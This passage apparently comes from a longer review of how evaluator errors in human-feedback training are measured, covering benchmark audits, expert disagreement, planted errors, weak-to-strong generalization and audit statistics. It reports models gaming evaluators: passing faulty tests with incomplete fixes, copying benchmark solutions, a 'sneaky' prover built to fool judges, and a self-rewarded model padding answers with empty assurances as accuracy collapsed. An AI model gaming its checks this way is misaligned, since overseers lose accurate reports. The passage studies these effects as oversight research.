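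Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several model families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They found that questions people find easy are also easier for models. But even the models that developers had enlarged and refined, including with human feedback, had no range of easy questions on which users could safely rely on them. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore still be hard to supervise, because people cannot use a question's difficulty to decide when to check the answer. Developers changed the models' size, data and fine-tuning together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback.

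### Which studies had human approval, real judges and independent truth

A direct test of the central claim would train a model on human approval, have real people judge its outputs, and compare their judgements with an independent measure of truth. The question-answering half of the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues did all three, but its reward model was not given the stories the questions were about. The political persuasion study used a properly informed reward and nearly met these conditions, but it measured changes of opinion. InstructGPT was trained on human approval and has both contractors' preferences and a truthfulness score, but these come from different sets of prompts, so they cannot show how often people approved a false answer.

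| Study | Reward from human approval? | Real people judged the outputs? | Independent truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, question answering | Yes, but the reward model lacked the story | Yes | Yes, answers set by readers with no time limit |
| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS* | No, a language model played the customer | Yes, 200 people after training | Yes, the product table |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | No, it reused the *RLHS* models | Only to check the automated labels | Yes, the product table |
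| Hackenburg and colleagues | Partly, from people's changes of opinion | Yes, 76,977 people | Mostly, a language model checked against professional fact-checkers |
| Khan and colleagues | No, a language model picked the arguments | Yes | Yes, answers set by readers with no time limit |
| Kirchner and colleagues | No, a small verifier and known answers | Yes, under time pressure | Yes, the answers to the problems |
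| Williams and Carroll | No, simulated users | No | No measure of factual accuracy |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Partly, user ratings were one signal among several | Yes, users and expert testers | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but on separate prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues | For some models, alongside other changes | Yes | Yes, scored test questions |

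## Where a truth independent of the evaluator can come from

The product table, answer keys and fact-checkers in these studies could expose people's mistakes because they did not have the same ones. Every source of truth has errors of its own, though, so an experimenter has to know how a source fails, especially whether it tends to reject right outputs or accept wrong ones.

### Answers that a program can check

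A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, or run code against unit tests. The answer's confidence, length and polish don't affect the result, so the program exposes errors those features cause in human evaluators. But people usually write the key or the tests, and any mistake in them recurs every time the program runs.

In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects without seeing the tests used to grade its fix. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the fix has broken nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

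OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that that review missed many faults. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests required a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

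The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. This selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject good code, which turn up among a model's failures, than tests that accept bad code, which turn up among the successes that OpenAI mostly did not examine.

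OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. The LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

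Some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used had the same weakness. A program that only looks finished can pass such tests and also fool a hurried reader, so in these cases the tests and the evaluator are wrong in the same way.

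A pass can also mean that the model has already seen the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model, in its written reasoning, recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

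Even mathematical answers can be wrong, because someone has to work them out. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A program checks a model's final answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

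These mathematicians knew their subjects and were not hurried, yet many of their problems contained errors. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the strongest solvers most. If a third of the keys were wrong, someone who solved every problem would score 67%, while a model that could solve almost none would lose almost nothing. The checking program can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a January 2026 correction to two problems, one that the grader had mishandled and one whose statement was wrong.

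A formal proof can be checked without an answer key, so a human evaluator's mistake about the answer can't enter the score. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, scored 3%, or about two problems. People still have to translate each conjecture into Lean, and if they mistranslate one, a valid proof may settle a different question.

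### Experts and people with more time

Such programs cannot check most advice and explanation, so experimenters turn to people who are better placed to judge. Extra time was enough for QuALITY because the answers are in the passage, but it is not enough when evaluators lack knowledge. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in each field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%. Experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the field got 65%.

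Giving the same people half an hour to recheck their hurried judgements of such questions would therefore help little. Relying on a single specialist is also risky, since the experts' answers differed from the official ones about a third of the time. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, keeps only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This makes its labels more reliable, though a mistake shared by the question's author and both checkers would survive the selection.

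In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, now called *sandwiching*, for studying supervision by people who know less than the model. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by training or questioning it, without help from the experts. The experts score the result only after the non-experts have finished. Keeping the experts out of the earlier stages matters because a model trained on their judgements could learn to exploit their mistakes too.

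Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and the other came from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
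|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The answer keys reveal errors and overconfidence that the participants could not have detected in their own work. With the model's help on MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. When the four people's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

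The votes also suggest that many of the errors were shared. If four people each answered 75.4% of questions correctly, made their mistakes independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options, a simple majority vote would be right about 92% of the time. The actual vote on MMLU, which gave confident answers more weight, was right only 78% of the time. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 93%, and the actual vote reached 86%. The gap is likely smaller there because participants could search the story for whatever the model had mentioned, and different people caught different mistakes. On MMLU they could consult only the model, so they tended to make the same errors it did.

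Bowman and colleagues departed from Cotra's design in ways that limit the result. They used answer keys instead of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a more capable model in practice. They also excluded the best participant on each task, because those two people outperformed the model unaided and so did not fit the design. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would perform, which nobody had measured.

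### When experts hold different standards

Experts supply a single truth only if they agree on what makes an answer right. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed rubric with eight five-point scales.

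The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The ICC ranged from 0.295 for how well a response showed active listening to 0.087 for whether it set proper boundaries and made clear what an AI system cannot do. By a common guideline, anything under 0.40 is poor. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a wrong label could do the most harm.

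On boundaries, one psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2. Another scored 170 responses as 4, including 163 that the first had scored as 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which corresponds to neither standard.

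The ICC of 0.087 overstates the conflict in one respect, because an ICC can hardly be high when one rater gives almost everything the same score. It does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. With only three raters, the study also cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists. It does show that qualified people can consistently apply different standards, and that joint training may not remove the difference.

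Part of this disagreement is about facts that anyone can check, such as whether a response states that it comes from an AI. Whether it should say so depends on the standard chosen, and experts may defend either answer. If a developer chooses a standard and writes it down, experts can judge whether responses meet it, and an evaluator who doesn't notice that a required warning is missing has made a mistake. Without a chosen standard, one psychiatrist's score of 2 is not evidence that another's 4 was wrong.

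### Planted errors

An experimenter who inserts an error, as Wu and Aji did, knows it is there without asking anyone and can count how often evaluators accept it. Because the truth comes from the person who planted the error, the method can expose mistakes shared by whole groups of evaluators, including experts. It does not measure how often a model makes such errors in ordinary use.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used planted errors to test whether a language model could help people notice flaws. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and a model trained on human examples wrote criticisms of it. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game.

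With the model's help, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries written by models and by people. They may have noticed more real problems, or the model may have prompted them to list more trivial ones. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they intended. Readers with the model's help found the intended flaw 50% more often than readers without it, an increase that trivial complaints would not have produced.

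McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers trained a critic model on these examples, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. They then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and it identified hundreds of errors. This is unusually direct evidence of error in human-derived gold labels, but the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, so its findings need confirmation.

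Planted errors may not resemble those a model learns to make in training. Contractors insert mistakes they think are plausible, while training on evaluators' approval favours whatever mistakes evaluators miss, including ones nobody would think to plant. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from the errors language models make naturally.

In the earlier three-answer example, a test with planted errors could miss a large rise in the false positive rate. If an experimenter planted obvious and convincing errors in the proportions that existed before training, the test would give a false positive rate of 34% at every stage, because the evaluators' habits never change. But after strong optimisation, the rate on the model's own errors was 90%.

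Where an answer key exists, the experimenter can mix the trained model's own wrong answers with correct ones for evaluators to judge. This is a closer match because the errors come from training, and the key still confirms that they are errors. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in effect did this. Another option is to train a model to write convincing wrong answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their "sneaky" prover. Its errors show what evaluators can miss when a model is optimised to fool them, which may be worse than anything ordinary training would produce.

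### Weak models in place of weak evaluators

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided human evaluators by using a small language model in their place. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on the results, including the mistakes. Because they also had the correct labels for the new examples, they could measure how much of the small model's error the large one had learned. They reported

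performance gap recovered = (large model taught by small one − small model) / (large model taught with correct labels − small model)

where each term is an accuracy. Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model taught by it scores 72%, and the large model taught with correct labels scores 80%. The large model has then recovered 60% of the gap. A large model that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

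Burns and colleagues found that large models trained on labels from small models usually outperformed the small models. Training on flawed labels therefore does not have to reproduce all of their flaws, which is somewhat reassuring about the human simulator described earlier, the component that learns to answer as its evaluators would. But if the experimenters had scored the large models against those labels, every correct disagreement with the labels would have counted as a mistake.

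The method's weakness is that it substitutes a small model for the human evaluator. A small model makes mistakes because it cannot do the task, whereas a hurried person is often misled by tone or apparent completeness. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than current large models imitate the errors of small ones. Language models learn from human-written text, which contains many human misconceptions. One of the study's tasks was also to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. The "correct" labels for that task were human preferences, so it could not reveal errors in human approval.

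### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show whether an output was right. A forecast comes true or does not, or a program that passed review crashes in use. In the simulated shop described earlier, customers first rated two chatbots almost equally, and the difference between them appeared after customers learned whether their purchases met their requirements. Outcomes can also expose errors that experts share. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

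The method works best when the outcome arrives soon and depends mainly on the output, as when software fails the first time someone runs it. Advice is harder to judge this way, because people sometimes do badly after good advice or recover despite bad advice. If 10% of people did badly after sound advice and 12% after unsound advice, an experimenter would need to follow about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The groups would also have to be comparable, which usually requires assigning people at random, and it would be unethical to assign anyone to receive harmful advice.

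For some tasks, the outcome comes too late to help. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of a response about mental health can unfold over months and years, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Some mistakes also leave no visible trace, like the overpriced dishwasher in the simulated shop.

### How much verified truth training needs

All these sources take more work than a quick human judgement, so it matters how many outputs an experimenter has to verify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found a case in which verifying a very small share was nearly enough. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to solve school mathematics problems. The same model evaluated each solution by answering the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The researchers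 used the answer key only to track accuracy.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model rewarded for correct answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answers and included empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging the results made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The researchers compare this to polling people who share a systematic bias.

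Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the true answer to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the longer training when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. They suggest that a few verified examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The logarithm in the reward may be another reason why so few verified answers were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.999 for a convincing wrong one. The wrong answer then gets about 0.1 more reward. If the evaluator has the true answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001 for the wrong one, which the logarithm turns into a loss of about 9.2. With verified answers on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.09, nearly as large as the gain. With 10%, it is 0.92,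 so convincing wrong answers get less reward on average than right ones.

If this explanation is right, the 1% figure depends heavily on the form of the reward. With a reward from 0 to 1, catching wrong answers on 1% of problems would lower the average reward for them by about 0.01, far too little to cancel a gain of 0.1. The evaluators were language models, and the task was school mathematics, where an evaluator that has the true number can easily compare it with the model's answer. In contrast, a person who receives a correct legal analysis still has to work out whether a differently worded one is wrong. The experiment is a good reason to try mixing verified answers into human feedback, but it does not establish how many would be needed.

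### A worked audit

An experimenter can also use verified truth to measure how often evaluators are wrong, without changing the training. Suppose evaluators have judged 100,000 outputs and accepted 80,000. The experimenter draws 200 of the accepted outputs at random and gives them to a better-informed judge, who has the source documents and no time limit, and who does not know the evaluators' reasons. The judge finds that 30 of the 200 are wrong.

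The estimated share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 30/200, or 15%. A standard 95% interval for a share p in a random sample of n is

p ± 1.96 √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

which gives 15% ± 5 points, or roughly 10% to 20%. The random draw is essential. If the experimenter had picked outputs that looked suspicious, the 15% would apply only to suspicious outputs.

To estimate the evaluator's false positive rate, the judge also has to check rejected outputs. Suppose the judge checks 100 of them and finds 60 wrong.

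| | Number of outputs | Wrong in the sample | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80,000 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 12,000 |
| Rejected | 20,000 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 12,000 |

Evaluators accepted half of the roughly 24,000 wrong outputs, so the false positive rate is about 50%. They also rejected about 8,000 correct outputs. The 80% approval rate is misleadingly close to the correctness rate of about 76% because the two kinds of mistake largely cancel out.

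The interval of 10% to 20% allows for the luck of the draw but not for the judge's own mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of wrong outputs and mistakenly condemns a share f of right ones, then

true share wrong = (share the judge finds wrong − f) / (s − f)

A judge who catches 80% of wrong outputs and marks 5% of right ones as wrong would report a 15% error rate when the true rate is about 13%. A judge who catches only half of the wrong outputs and never marks a right one as wrong would also report 15%, but the true rate would be 30%, well outside the interval. The experimenter can estimate the catch rate s and the false alarm rate f by mixing in outputs already known to be right or wrong, including planted errors, though s may be much lower for the errors the model learned to make in training.

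A sample of 200 can also miss rare errors. If the judge had found none, up to about 1.5% of accepted outputs could still be wrong. If an error in some cases could kill someone, the experimenter should sample those cases separately and more heavily.

The result applies to one model and one group of evaluators. In the three-answer example, audits of 200 approved answers each would have found about 60 errors before training, 52 after moderate optimisation and 124 after strong optimisation. A developer who relied on the second audit and kept training would have had no warning of the later increase.

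Small repeated audits can detect a change that large, but not a gradual one. If one audit of 200 outputs found 30 errors and a second found 45, the estimated rise in the error rate would be 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20%, the experimenter would need about 900 outputs in each audit. At 15 minutes per output, each audit would take 225 hours.

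A developer may also want to train on the judge's corrections, since they are better labels than the originals. Training then rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes as well, and the same judge cannot detect them. The next audit needs a different source of truth, or a judge whose verdicts the developer has kept out of training.
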